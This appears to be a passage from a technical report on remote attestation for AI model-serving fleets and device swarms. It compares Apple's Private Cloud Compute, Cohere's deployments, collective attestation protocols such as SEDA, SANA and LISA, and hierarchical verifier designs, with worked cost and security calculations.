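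Apple also requires at least two independent roots of trust for components that could leak user data. It keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that takes no outside input, so an attacker who exploits a bug in the program that reads requests does not immediately get the keys. Google runs the machines, but Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview period, so the announcement describes more than users had on the first day. Husain and Nguyen note that the new hardware adds independent roots of trust but also requires users to trust more vendors and supply chains.

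### Cohere's replicas

Cohere applies one policy to all the replicas in a customer's deployment. Only replicas that satisfy it may serve encrypted traffic, and the private keys stay inside the attested virtual machines. The customer's proxy, a program between the customer's applications and the service, encrypts each request to an attested key before the request reaches the load balancer.

Cohere publishes its policies as signed releases. On AMD machines, the proxy installs a release only after checking a signature that ties the release to a public log. The code is open source and its builds are reproducible, so a customer can rebuild the software and compare the measurements, which Apple's users cannot do. Cohere doesn't describe anything like Apple's anonymous routing, perhaps because each deployment serves a known customer.

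| | Apple's PCC | Cohere | Weight Custody Manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts on the evidence | The user's device | The customer's proxy | The builder's key broker |
| What a passing instance gets | The user's request | The customer's request | The key to the weights |
| Where the approval is | Public log of releases | Signed policy releases | Conditions signed by the builder |
| When the check happens | Before the device sends a request | At each session | At each launch |

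Cohere's app shows a green shield beside each protected model. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* warns customers not to treat the shield as proof, because nothing ties it to the server that handled a particular request. The proxy provides the protection by refusing to connect when a check fails.

### The cost of checking every machine

In a fleet of 10,000 servers with eight GPUs each, every server produces one CPU report and eight GPU reports, so a full round of checks involves 10,000 × 9 = 90,000 reports. If the operator repeats the round every hour, the verifier receives 90,000 ÷ 3,600 = 25 reports a second.

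Verifying these reports takes little computation. In a test on Amazon's Nitro system, *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) found that verifying an attestation document took 4.85 milliseconds or less in 95 percent of cases. At that speed, 25 reports a second would use about an eighth of one processor core. NVIDIA's GPU reports take more work to verify, but two cores would be enough even if each report took ten times as long.

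The table shows the load at other intervals, using the same 4.85 milliseconds. The last two columns show how long a change can go unseen if it happens at a random moment between checks.

| Interval between checks | Reports per second | Processor cores needed | Average time unseen | Longest time unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1,500 | 7.3 | 30 seconds | 1 minute |
| 5 minutes | 300 | 1.5 | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
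| 1 hour | 25 | 0.12 | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 1 day | 1 | 0.005 | 12 hours | 1 day |

Gathering evidence and fetching certificates takes longer than checking signatures. Schambach and colleagues measured roughly 1.2 seconds per attestation with Intel's certificates already stored on the host. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 servers checked hourly would have about three attestations in progress at any time. Eight GPUs per server would make each attestation take longer, but a verifier can easily handle dozens at once. A verifier that had to fetch certificates from Intel and NVIDIA every time would also depend on the speed and availability of their services.

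The server being checked can become a bottleneck too. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes a test in which many threads inside an AMD virtual machine request reports through the same interface, so later requests may have to wait for earlier ones. If 200 hospitals challenged one server at the same moment, the last might wait much longer than the first. The passport model avoids this because the hospitals share one result. Having the servers check each other directly would be far worse. *Careful Whisper* (2025) points out that the number of checks then grows with the square of the number of servers, which for 10,000 servers means almost 100 million checks a round.

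Hashing the weights again every hour would take more server time than checking all the reports. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reports that measuring models with 7 to 9 billion parameters took 58 to 65 seconds. At a minute per server, each round would take 167 server-hours across 10,000 servers, and larger models would take longer. Services therefore tend to hash the weights only once, when they load them.

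### Keeping the reference values up to date

A verifier can process 25 reports a second only if it has the expected values for each one. Obtaining those values is probably the harder part, because they come from several companies that release updates on their own schedules. Cohere, for instance, runs its service in Microsoft's Azure cloud, where the launch measurement on AMD machines covers Microsoft's firmware. If Microsoft updated the firmware on a tenth of a 10,000-server fleet before the new value reached the verifier, 1,000 healthy servers would fail attestation.

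The number of valid combinations also grows quickly. Suppose a fleet is partway through several updates, with two firmware versions, three kernels, two serving programs and two sets of weights. A policy that lists acceptable values for each component needs only 2 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 9 entries, but it accepts all 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations, which may include untested ones, such as a new serving program with old weights. A policy that lists whole combinations is safer but may need up to 24 entries, or 48 if the fleet adds a second GPU driver.

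Verifying a fleet takes less work when the platform and the services are checked separately. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which several pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs containers, share one Intel confidential virtual machine. The machine records the platform's measurements once and then locks the register that holds them. Each pod's identity, including a hash of its specification, goes into the free field of a signed report. A verifier can then keep one set of reference values for the platform and another for each service, so updating a service doesn't change the platform's values.

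In a draft submitted to the IETF, engineers describe having to adjust policies whenever evidence changes as a possible "adoption blocker". They propose that a broker check the changing evidence and issue each workload a stable identity. The argument that reference values are the bottleneck is based on complaints like this and the arithmetic above, not on failure records from a large fleet. It is weaker for Apple's data centres, because Apple makes the chips, the operating system and the serving software and can publish their measurements together.

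### Changes that a check misses

If a server passes at 9:00 and somebody alters it at 9:01, an hourly check cannot catch the change until 10:00. In a related setting, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026, *Attestation is All You Need*) monitored the behaviour of AI agents on a computing cluster. They collected evidence every second and detected their test attacks with a median delay of less than a second. Model servers could send evidence that often too, but the verifier would have to handle 90,000 reports a second for the fleet in the table.

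More frequent reports help only if an attack changes what they contain. If an attacker loads a new program at 9:01 and measured software records it in one of Intel's run-time registers, the entry will still be there at 10:00. If the attacker instead exploits a bug in a program that is already running, the register may get no new entry, in which case every later report will look the same as the first.

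Many services perform attestation only at launch. NVIDIA's key-release sequence performs it before the server accepts traffic and includes no later check. Cohere repeats the check during operation, on AMD machines whenever the proxy fetches a key and on Intel machines whenever a token needs renewing.

A flaw in PCC shows what can happen when attestation leaves out some of a node's configuration. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), which Apple submitted to the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, the company confirms that an attacker in a privileged network position may have been able to leak sensitive information. Apple attributes the problem to the handling of file paths and says release 5E290.3 fixes it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the flaw's severity 6.5 out of 10 and listed no known exploitation.

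Apple's entry does not mention attestation. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* describes how the flaw affected it, based on the account of the researcher who found the flaw. During start-up, a malicious software package could place files on a part of the node's storage that remains writable. One such file could make a logging service send its data, including request identifiers, token counts and response times, to an outside server. The node's attestation covered the approved software but not these files, so an altered node looked the same as a clean one. The researcher showed this only in Apple's research environment and did not test production servers.

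Apple has therefore confirmed the flaw and the repair, but the evidence for the attestation gap is the researcher's account. The repair improves the validation of file paths, which blocks this way of planting the files, but it would not by itself make attestation cover them if they were planted another way. The gap matters beyond this one bug because Apple's security guide also has a chapter on settings that can change while a node is running, according to ConductAtlas's contents list.

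### Updates, revocation and rollback

Suppose the company wants to install a new serving program on the hospital's 5,000 servers. It has to publish the new measurement first, because any server that starts the new release before the verifiers have that measurement will fail attestation. It can then update the servers in batches and withdraw the old measurement after the last batch.

Loading the weights sets a minimum time for the update. With Yin and Wang's 59 GiB model, loading alone would take about 1.6 hours for twenty batches of 250 servers using their standard loader, and less than three minutes using their faster one. A shorter update also reduces how long the verifiers have to accept the old release.

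Withdrawing a measurement does not stop a server immediately. The longest delay is roughly

time for the new policy to reach the verifier + interval between checks + lifetime of an issued result.

If these are 10, 60 and 5 minutes, a withdrawn release could keep receiving records for 75 minutes. If the service checks only at launch, the 60 minutes is replaced by the time until the next restart, so an operator who finds a serious flaw has to restart the affected servers as well as update the list.

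Chip makers can revoke certificates, and verifiers can raise the minimum firmware version. For AMD machines, Cohere tells customers to expect firmware at or above the policy's minimum. On Intel machines, out-of-date firmware produces a warning, and the customer is advised to check Intel's security advisories before deciding whether to accept it. A hospital that looks only at the overall pass could miss the warning. A verifier that refreshes its stored revocation lists once a day may also accept a revoked key for most of that day.

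An operator may need to roll back to an older release when an update is faulty, but an attacker can use rollback to restore a version with a known vulnerability. The old release still has a valid signature and remains in the log, which is append-only. PCC releases from before 5E290.3, for example, stayed in the log after Apple fixed the flaw. A verifier therefore needs a separate rule for which logged releases are still acceptable, such as a minimum version or an expiry date. An operator that raises the minimum too early can't return to the last good release, but waiting too long gives an attacker more time to exploit the vulnerable one.

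An attacker may also be able to roll back the policy. Cohere's proxy fetches new policies for AMD machines from GitHub and verifies their signatures, so GitHub cannot forge one. Cohere says that the proxy therefore depends on GitHub only for availability, but availability affects security when a release has to be revoked. Someone who blocked the download could keep a proxy on an old policy that still approves a withdrawn release, unless the proxy rejects policies past a certain age. Cohere reports the policy's version and hash with each result, and the hospital can compare them with the latest release if it learns about that release by another route.

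## Collective attestation, in which devices check each other

The hospital's verifier can reach each of its 5,000 servers over a fast network, but other fleets are harder to reach. Suppose a company runs a small vision model on 1,000 drones that inspect power lines. Each drone has a slow processor. Its radio reaches only the nearest drones, so its evidence has to pass through other drones to reach the verifier.

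In collective attestation, neighbouring devices check each other, combine the results and send the verifier one short answer. Researchers developed it for sensors, factory controllers and groups of robots, and many of them call it swarm attestation. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) compares 40 such protocols. The first was *SEDA* (Asokan, Brasser and colleagues, 2015), and most of the later ones are attempts to fix something in it.

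### SEDA step by step

The operator enrols each device once, giving it its software, a certificate for the hash of that software, a signing key with its own certificate, and the operator's public key. When two devices become neighbours, they exchange certificates, store each other's expected hash and agree on a secret key that only they share. Because neighbours hold each other's expected hashes, the verifier doesn't need to know what software any particular device should run.

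The verifier starts a check by sending a nonce to any one device, called the initiator. The initiator picks a session number and sends it to its neighbours, which pass it on to theirs. Each device treats the first neighbour that sends it the number as its parent, and rejects later requests with the same number. These links form a spanning tree, which connects every device without loops. Nobody has to plan the tree, and no device is counted twice.

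The answers travel back up. Once a device has heard from its children, it sends its parent two message authentication codes (MACs), which are short tags that only somebody with the shared key can compute. The first covers the parent's nonce and the hash of the device's current software. The parent computes the same tag from the hash it stored at enrolment, and the child passes if the two match. The second protects two counts for the devices below the child: how many passed, and how many took part. The parent then works out its own counts by adding up, over all its children:

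devices passed = (1 if the child passed, otherwise 0) + the child's count of passes

devices taking part = 1 + the child's count of participants

In a tree of seven devices, the initiator has two children, and each of them has two children of its own. If one device on the bottom row runs altered software, its parent reports one pass out of two, while the other parent reports two out of two. The initiator adds its own two children, which both pass, and gets five passes out of six.

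The initiator signs these counts together with its own software hash and the verifier's nonce. The verifier has only this one signature to check, however many devices there are, and accepts only if both counts equal the size of the network minus one. The check also fails if a device doesn't answer, because that device is missing from the total. Basic SEDA does not identify the device that failed. Asokan and colleagues describe an extension that adds the names of failed devices to the answer, which makes the messages longer.

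SEDA assumes an attacker who can put malware on any device and read, alter or forge any message, but who cannot physically open a device. Each device needs read-only memory for the attestation code and a memory protection unit that lets only that code use the keys. Malware on a parent therefore cannot change the counts. SEDA also assumes that the operator is honest and that the network stays connected and keeps the same topology during the check. It does not defend against radio jamming.

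### Twenty levels for a million devices

In a balanced binary tree, each level has twice as many devices as the one above, so a tree with L levels holds

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(L−1) = 2^L − 1 devices.

If each parent has two children, twenty levels hold 1,048,575 devices. Devices on the same level work at the same time, so the duration of a check depends mainly on the number of levels, and doubling the fleet adds only one level. With twelve children per parent, seven levels would be enough for a million devices, but each parent would have to check more tags one after another. In simulations by Asokan and colleagues on their slower hardware, the best number of neighbours was two for networks of 10 or 100 devices and four for networks of 1,000 or 10,000.

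The simulations covered networks of 10 to 1,000,000 devices, with a 20-millisecond delay on each link, and used timings for two minimal security designs. On TrustLite, running at 24 MHz, every tree finished within 1.6 seconds. On SMART, at 8 MHz, the plotted times stay below 25 seconds. However, the SMART plots seem to leave out the signature that the initiator has to make, since the paper estimates that one signature takes 56.9 seconds on SMART. With the signature included, a million devices would need a little over a minute.

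The shape of the network affects how long attestation takes much more than the signature does. In a chain, where each device has one child, the levels must work one at a time. By the paper's formula, attesting a chain of a million SMART devices could take more than five days.

Asokan and colleagues also suggest checking a random sample. They calculate that in networks of more than 100,000 devices, sampling about 9 percent gives a confidence level of 95 percent and a confidence interval of 1 percent. This gives a good estimate of what share of the fleet is healthy, but it would miss a single altered device 91 percent of the time.

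### What a dishonest parent can hide

An attacker who opens one device and extracts its keys can forge that device's result and the results of all its descendants. The damage depends on where the device sits. In the 20-level tree, counting the initiator as level 1, a device on level k controls the results of

2^(21−k) − 1 devices, including itself.

| Level | Devices on this level | Results one dishonest device controls | Share of the fleet |
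|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 524,287 | 50% |
| 5 | 16 | 65,535 | 6.2% |
| 10 | 512 | 2,047 | 0.2% |
| 15 | 16,384 | 63 | 0.006% |
| 20 | 524,288 | 1 | 0.0001% |

Half the devices are on the bottom level and have no devices below them, so an attacker who opens a device at random controls only about 19 results on average. (Each device's result is controlled by the device itself and every device above it, so the average number of results controlled equals the average level.) An attacker who can choose a device just below the initiator controls half the fleet's results.

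The verifier can make it hard for an attacker to keep a good position in the tree by choosing a new initiator at random for each check, since a device near the top of one tree will probably be near the bottom of the next. Asokan and colleagues propose a stronger defence, having both the parent and the grandparent check each device. The attacker then has to open two neighbouring devices, but every check takes more computation and messages.

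### Combining signatures without trusting the parents

*SANA*, published by Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues in 2016, removed the need to trust the parents. It separates the devices the verifier wants to check from aggregators, which pass requests down the tree and combine the answers on the way up. An aggregator can be an ordinary router or a cloud server that nobody has checked.

Every healthy device signs the same message, which includes the verifier's nonce and a hash representing the approved software. Each device i has a secret number x_i and a public key g^(x_i), where g is a fixed, public value. Its signature on a message m is H(m)^(x_i), where H is a hash function. An aggregator combines signatures by multiplying them:

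H(m)^(x₁) × H(m)^(x₂) × … = H(m)^(x₁ + x₂ + …)

The verifier holds the product of all the public keys, which is g^(x₁ + x₂ + …). A function called a pairing lets it check that the two exponents are equal without learning what they are. One check covers any number of healthy devices. If a device's signature is missing, the exponents differ and the check fails.

A device running unapproved software signs that software's hash instead, and the combined answer lists the device and its hash separately, so the verifier learns which devices failed and what they are running. The answer is 32 bytes long if every device is healthy. Each failed device adds 32 bytes and each distinct bad hash adds 20, so if 100 drones had all missed the same update, the answer would be 32 + 3,200 + 20 = 3,252 bytes long.

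An aggregator has no signing key, so it cannot make an altered device look healthy, but it can still corrupt the combined result. *CoRA*, which proposes another protocol for sensor networks, describes an attacker who removes a device and adds a random value in place of its signature. The verifier can tell that the combined signature is invalid but cannot trace the bad value to its source, and the attacker can repeat this at every check.

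SANA withstands malware on the checked devices and an attacker with full control of the aggregators, including physical control. Only the checked devices need the read-only memory and memory protection, and an attacker who physically opens one can forge only that device's result. The owner must be honest because it distributes the list of approved hashes and issues the tokens a verifier needs to start a check. If checks didn't require tokens, a stranger could keep the whole network busy by sending requests.

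Ambrosin and colleagues report a simulated time of 2.5 seconds for a million devices. One signature took 2.2 seconds on their low-end test chip, and all the devices sign at once, so signing would account for most of that time. When they simulated a network of only low-end devices, SANA took longer than SEDA because its signatures take far more computation than SEDA's tags.

### How much the verifier learns

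If the drone company's verifier learns only whether the whole fleet passed, one altered drone means recalling all 1,000. *LIghtweight Swarm Attestation* (Carpent, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2017) proposes a scale for how much a protocol tells the verifier. The lowest level is a single bit for the whole network. The higher levels are, in order, a count of the devices that passed, a list of them, and that list with a map of how the devices connect. More detail takes more bandwidth, so the paper suggests asking for the single bit first and repeating the check with a list if the network fails.

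Carpent and colleagues also designed two protocols, LISA-α and LISA-s. In LISA-α, each device sends its own report and the others only forward it. In LISA-s, each parent checks its children's reports and forwards a list of the devices that passed. They emulated both on networks of up to 40 devices, using the real Linux network software. With 40 devices, LISA-α sent about three times as many bytes per device as LISA-s. But LISA-s took about twice as long when each device had 1 MB of memory to hash, and eight times as long with 100 MB, because a device hashes its own memory only after its children have reported, so the hashing happens one level of the tree at a time.

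Both protocols assume an attacker who can use malware and interfere with nearby messages but can't physically attack devices. The hardware is like SEDA's, with a protected counter to stop replays. In the basic version, all devices share one secret key with the verifier. Carpent and colleagues argue that this is as safe as separate keys if malware can't read the key, but an attacker who opened a single device could impersonate the whole fleet and the verifier.

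Giving each device its own key would limit the damage, especially in LISA-α, where the verifier checks a tag from every device. A compromised relay could then withhold a report but not forge one. In LISA-s, the verifier receives only the names that a parent passes on, so a compromised parent near the top of the tree could still report thousands of altered devices as unaltered.

### Noticing that a device has gone

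An attacker may be able to physically capture a deployed device, such as a drone that has landed in a field. Under DARPA, a 2016 protocol whose name stands for "device attestation resilient to physical attacks", devices exchange regular signals, called heartbeats, and treat any device that stops sending them as suspect. The protocol relies on the assumption that an attacker has to take a device out of the network for some time to extract its keys. Carpent and colleagues regard detecting such absences as the only practical defence short of putting tamper-resistant hardware in every device.

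Asokan and colleagues worked out a version for SEDA. Let X be the shortest time in which an attacker could open a device, T the time to run a presence check and broadcast the result, and t the time for the broadcast alone. The interval between checks must then be less than

X − 2T − t.

If opening a drone takes at least 30 minutes, T is 2 minutes and t is 1 minute, the drones must check each other at least every 25 minutes. If a drone misses a check, the others exclude it from later checks before the attacker can finish extracting its keys. Each drone needs a roughly synchronised clock and a list of all the others. Because the messages carry names instead of counts, the time a check takes grows in proportion to the size of the fleet. In simulations of trees of up to 200,000 devices, checks took up to several minutes.

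A drone with a flat battery, or one behind a hill, looks the same as a stolen one. A short interval therefore excludes many drones that haven't been stolen, while a long one gives a thief more time. According to its abstract, reproduced in CPS-VO's *Biblio*, the 2019 protocol PASTA can tolerate arbitrary device outages, detects physical attacks far more robustly than earlier protocols, and scales to millions of devices.

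### Devices that move or work unattended

SEDA, SANA and LISA all need the network to hold its shape while the devices compute their answers. Drones in flight may not manage that. Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, let each device measure itself on a schedule and hand over the results later. Each record contains

the time, the hash of the memory at that time, and a MAC over both.

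The drone can keep its records in ordinary memory. Malware could delete them but cannot forge replacements, and the verifier would notice the gap. When the drone comes within range, it only has to read and send its records. On a 1 GHz test board, this took 0.015 milliseconds, compared with 286 milliseconds for a fresh measurement of 10 MB. The drones could also relay their records through each other with LISA-α.

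A history of measurements can reveal malware that has already left. If the drone measures itself every hour and malware arrives at a random moment and stays for 15 minutes, a measurement will catch it 25 percent of the time. Malware timed to a known schedule could always avoid measurement, so ERASMUS can also choose irregular times with a secret random-number generator. Even when a measurement catches the malware, the company might not find out for 25 hours if measurements are hourly and collected once a day.

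ERASMUS needs a clock that software cannot change. Otherwise malware could delete an incriminating record, set the clock back and leave, and the clean drone would then produce a good record for the same time. ERASMUS also uses the same kind of protected code and key as SEDA or, on larger chips, a small operating-system kernel whose developers have mathematically proved its isolation. ERASMUS does not defend against an attacker who opens the drone.

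| Protocol | Attacker it is meant to withstand | Trusted parts | What opening one device gives the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEDA | Malware and control of the network | Protected code and keys in every device | Results for that device and all below it |
| SANA | Malware on checked devices, full control of aggregators | Protected code and keys in checked devices | That device's result |
| LISA, basic version | Malware and control of nearby messages | Protected code, key and counter | The key that the whole fleet shares |
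| SEDA with absence detection | The above, plus slow physical attacks | SEDA's parts and synchronised clocks | Little, if the others notice the absence in time |
| ERASMUS | Malware, including malware that leaves | Protected code, key and clock | That device's records |

Later protocols differ mostly in who does the checking. According to Ahmadi and colleagues, the devices in PADS share results until they agree on the state of the whole network, and the relying party can then ask any of them for it. In SCRAPS, a program on a blockchain checks the measurements. *ESAU* (2026) describes networks where devices publish messages and subscribe to the ones they need, and where the checking is done by a cloud service that the owner does not have to trust.

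### When a tree beats direct checking

A tree saves the most time when the link to the verifier is slow. With the sizes that Asokan and colleagues use, a report is 180 bytes, made up of a 20-byte hash, a 40-byte signature and two 60-byte certificates. Sending a million such reports over a single 250-kilobit-per-second ZigBee link, a type of radio link common in small devices, would take 96 minutes. A 10-gigabit-per-second data-centre link could carry them in 0.14 seconds, or about 14 seconds if each server's evidence were a hundred times as large.

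Processing is not much of an obstacle for servers either. A verifier needs 48.5 seconds of one core's time to check 10,000 reports directly, at the 4.85 milliseconds per report measured on Amazon's Nitro system. Ambrosin and colleagues timed SANA's operations on a small Amazon server, where checking a combined signature took about 8 milliseconds if every device was healthy. Combining the public keys takes another 3.3 seconds for 10,000 servers, but the verifier has to repeat this only when the fleet changes. SANA would therefore save less than a minute of processor time per round. Somebody would also have to check that each signing key belongs to protected software on a genuine server before relying on the combined signature, and that check requires ordinary attestation.

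The combined answer is also less useful to the hospital, because a count of 5,000 healthy servers does not include the key that the hospital's software needs to encrypt a record. The operator must also know which server failed so it can remove that server from service. Direct checks provide both the key and the identity of the failed server. If one verifier can't handle all the servers, the operator can add more verifiers.

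Trees make more sense for the drones, which may have no other route to the verifier. They also suit a verifier with little computing power, such as an engineer's phone, and a contractor who is allowed to know whether a factory's machines are healthy but not what software they run.

### Drones that carry a model

None of the experiments described above used a device that runs an AI model, so estimates of how well these protocols would work on the drones rest largely on calculation. All but six of the designs that Ahmadi and colleagues tabulate measure only program memory, where a device keeps its instructions. A model's weights are data, so these designs would miss a substituted model, as a container's hash does on a server, unless the measuring code also hashed the weights. It could do so, since weights don't normally change while a model is in use.

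The other problem is the time it takes to hash a large model. In the LISA experiments, Carpent and colleagues used a hashing speed of 0.0429 seconds per megabyte, taken from a Raspberry Pi 2, a small hobbyist computer. At that speed, a drone would need about 43 seconds to hash a 1 GB model. In LISA-α, all 1,000 drones could do this at nearly the same time. In LISA-s, they would hash one level at a time, and a balanced binary tree of 1,000 drones has ten levels, so the check would take more than seven minutes. The SEDA simulation times would be of little use here because their formula has no separate term for hashing a large memory.

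On some hardware, the drone couldn't do anything else while it was hashing. SMART switches off interrupts during attestation so that malware cannot interfere. Switching them off would be dangerous if the same processor kept the drone in the air. TrustLite allows interrupts. With ERASMUS, the company could schedule measurements for when a drone is on the ground, and stagger them so that only part of the fleet is busy at once.

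Checking a hash of the program and weights would not detect an attack that changes only the order in which the program's instructions run. Wang, Sun and Yao have extended collective attestation to cover that order in embedded devices such as drones and cars.

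## Hierarchies of verifiers

The hospital's 5,000 servers can all reach a verifier directly, but one verifier may not be able to appraise all of a server's evidence. A server with eight GPUs sends an Intel report, eight NVIDIA reports and measurements of a serving program that neither company wrote. The verifier needs reference values, endorsements and a policy for each of these.

*Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang et al., 2026) gives several reasons why one organisation rarely has all the information needed for verification. A manufacturer may not want to reveal its reference values or how often they change, and a verifier's owner may want to keep its policy private. Hardware also changes, for example when a data centre installs thousands of new accelerators that its verifier doesn't recognise. Keeping a single verifier up to date may cost more than anyone is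 willing to pay.

According to the IETF's minutes (2025), Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, asked why vendors would not release their policies. The draft's proponents cited intellectual property and cost. Sardar (2026) argues in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* that such secrecy forces users to trust vendors blindly. The secrecy matters less for NVIDIA's GPUs, because a verifier can download NVIDIA's signed reference manifests and make the comparison itself. Cost and convenience are probably the stronger reasons to use NVIDIA's own service for them.

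### Splitting the evidence or passing it along

In the draft's hierarchical pattern, a lead verifier receives all the evidence together. If the evidence is signed as a whole, the lead verifier checks that signature and stops if it is invalid. It then sends the CPU's part to one component verifier and the GPUs' part to another. Each returns a signed partial result. The lead verifier checks those signatures, combines the results, applies any policy of its own and issues one aggregated result.

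Some attesters sign only the whole bundle, so the parts have no signatures once the lead verifier splits it. The lead verifier then has to sign each part, and the component verifier has to trust that the lead verifier hasn't changed anything. If each chip has signed its own report, the component verifier can check that signature directly.

The lead verifier and each component verifier must trust each other fully, and each stores the key it needs to check the other's signatures. The component verifiers don't need any information about each other. The hospital checks only the lead verifier's signature, but it still depends on component verifiers it may not know about.

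In the cascaded pattern, the first verifier appraises the part it understands and passes the complete evidence and its partial result to the next. The last verifier combines all the results and sends the aggregate back along the chain. Neighbouring verifiers must trust each other fully. The hospital must trust every verifier, because it may contact any of them.

A chain is also slower. Suppose three verifiers each need 200 milliseconds for an appraisal, and a message between verifiers takes 50. A lead verifier that consults all three at once has their answers in 50 + 200 + 50 = 300 milliseconds. A chain needs 3 × 200 milliseconds for the appraisals and 4 × 50 for the messages, or 800 in total.

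The hybrid pattern joins the two. For example, the second verifier in a chain may act as lead verifier for all the remaining components.

| | Hierarchical | Cascaded | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who divides the work | The lead verifier | Each verifier takes its own part | Each verifier in the chain, then a lead verifier |
| Who receives all the evidence | The lead verifier | Every verifier | Every verifier in the chain |
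| Whom the hospital trusts directly | The lead verifier | Every verifier | Every verifier it may contact |
| Who enforces freshness | The lead verifier | The first verifier | The first verifier |

The draft has no separate freshness rule for the hybrid pattern, so that entry follows from the rules for the other two. In every pattern, the nonce or timestamp has to travel to the other verifiers and back with their results. Otherwise an attacker could insert an old partial result into a new aggregate.

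The draft does not specify the message formats or how a verifier finds the right other verifier for each component. In March 2026, Deshpande and colleagues reported that a lead verifier in Project Veraison, an open-source verification project, was still in progress. The patterns described here come from the draft's version of 5 May 2026, which was due to expire on 6 November 2026.

Sardar also objects on privacy grounds, because a lead verifier sees as much evidence as a single verifier would, and the component verifiers see some of it too. Thomas Fossati, a contributor to the draft, replied on the working group's mailing list that the lead verifier could forward parts of the evidence that it cannot read. Sardar answered that the version under discussion had no such mechanism. Deshpande (2026) responded by citing the draft's statement that careful design can keep any one verifier from seeing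 all the evidence.

The May version recommends encrypting sensitive evidence for its intended verifier but does not define how. Sardar's objection therefore holds for any system that follows the patterns without adding encryption, and it applies most strongly to the chain, where every verifier receives everything. The objection matters less in the hospital's case than it would if the attesters were people's phones, because the evidence describes the operator's servers and contains no patient data.

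### Where existing services fit

NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service is a component verifier for GPUs and NVSwitches. According to NVIDIA, the service returns an overall token plus a separate token for each chip.

Intel Trust Authority can act as a lead verifier. As Intel (2026) describes it, the service appraises the CPU's evidence itself, forwards the GPUs' evidence to NVIDIA, and puts NVIDIA's findings into its own signed token. A customer can write a single Intel policy with rules for the CPU, the GPUs and combinations of the two.

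Under this arrangement, Intel issues no token if NVIDIA's service is unavailable. Cohere's customers accept Intel tokens for only a few minutes, so a half-hour outage at NVIDIA could stop every Intel machine in a deployment from receiving requests. Intel offers a local verifier that appraises the GPUs without calling NVIDIA's attestation service, but it still relies on NVIDIA for reference manifests and certificate status.

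On AMD machines, the lead verifier is Cohere's proxy, which runs on the customer's premises and checks NVIDIA's signature on the GPU verdict before applying its policy. This gives the hospital more control but weaker proof to show others. An auditor can verify a token signed by Intel, but cannot verify the proxy's record afterwards because, as Cohere explains, the proxy signs it with a temporary key.

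Microsoft Azure Attestation, a cloud provider's own verifier, appraises confidential virtual machines in Azure and issues signed tokens. The result format by Kostal and colleagues is meant for Azure machines with NVIDIA GPUs. Its GPU fields include the status from a token that NVIDIA's verifier generates, so a service that issued results in this format would be a lead verifier with NVIDIA's beneath it. Another field summarises whether the virtual machine meets Azure's compliance baseline, and a hospital that relies on this field accepts Microsoft's definition of that baseline.

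### One request to an eight-GPU server

Suppose a nurse submits a record, and the hospital's software is evaluating a server with an Intel CPU and eight NVIDIA GPUs. The hospital accepts tokens from Intel Trust Authority.

The server's virtual machine gets a nonce from Intel and requests a signed report from each GPU. It puts a hash of the nonce and its own public encryption key into the free field of the CPU's report, which Intel's quoting enclave signs. It then sends the CPU report and the eight GPU reports to Intel in one request.

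Intel checks the CPU's report and forwards the eight GPU reports to NVIDIA. For each GPU, NVIDIA checks the report, two reference manifests and the revocation status of the certificates behind all three. NVIDIA then signs an overall result that contains a hash of the detailed findings for each GPU. Intel verifies this result, copies the findings into its own token, applies the policy and signs the token.

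| Signer | What it signs | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| The eight GPUs | One report each | 8 |
| Intel's quoting enclave | The CPU's report | 1 |
| NVIDIA's revocation service | Answers about three certificate chains per GPU | 24 or more |
| NVIDIA's attestation service | The overall GPU result | 1, plus 8 if it signs each GPU's findings separately |
| Intel Trust Authority | The final token | 1 |

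The total is at least 35. Identical GPUs have the same manifests, so the total would be lower if NVIDIA reused its revocation answers for those manifests. The total excludes the certificates and manifests, which NVIDIA and Intel signed earlier, and the signatures that set up encrypted connections. If a separate service had appraised the CPU, it would also have signed a partial result.

The hospital's software checks only the last signature. It then confirms that the token has not expired and that the server's public key matches the hash in the CPU's report. The token shows the CPU's measurements, one true-or-false result for all the GPUs, and findings for each GPU, including its model, its driver and firmware versions, and whether debug mode was off. If everything meets the hospital's rules, the software encrypts the record to the server's public key.

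Intel's sample token includes NVIDIA's findings as ordinary fields under Intel's signature, without NVIDIA's signature. The hospital therefore relies on Intel to have checked NVIDIA's signature and copied the findings correctly. Intel describes the CPU's and GPUs' evidence as independent, so the hospital also relies on the approved software in the virtual machine to use the GPUs it attested.

One request to Intel can cover at most eight GPUs. A rack with 72 GPUs would need nine requests, which would return nine tokens, so somebody would have to add another layer to combine them.

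### What a combined verdict leaves out

If Intel passed on only a single pass or fail for the whole server, the operator could not tell a revoked GPU certificate from an unapproved kernel. Nine components that can each pass or fail have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of results, and 511 of them would produce the same fail.

That forces the operator to take healthy GPUs out of service along with faulty ones. If every server in the hospital's fleet had eight GPUs, the fleet would have 40,000. If one GPU in a thousand failed, about 40 would fail, mostly on different servers. The operator would have to take roughly 320 GPUs out of service because it wouldn't know which 40 were at fault. With a separate finding for each GPU, it could replace only those 40, or give the healthy GPUs to smaller models in the meantime.

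Two servers may also both pass with different driver versions, and a pass alone does not show such differences. If NVIDIA announced a flaw in one version at noon, a hospital that had kept detailed tokens could find out which servers had used it that morning. With only passes, the hospital would have to attest the fleet again and still would not learn what had been running earlier. It also could not enforce a stricter minimum version than the verifier's own.

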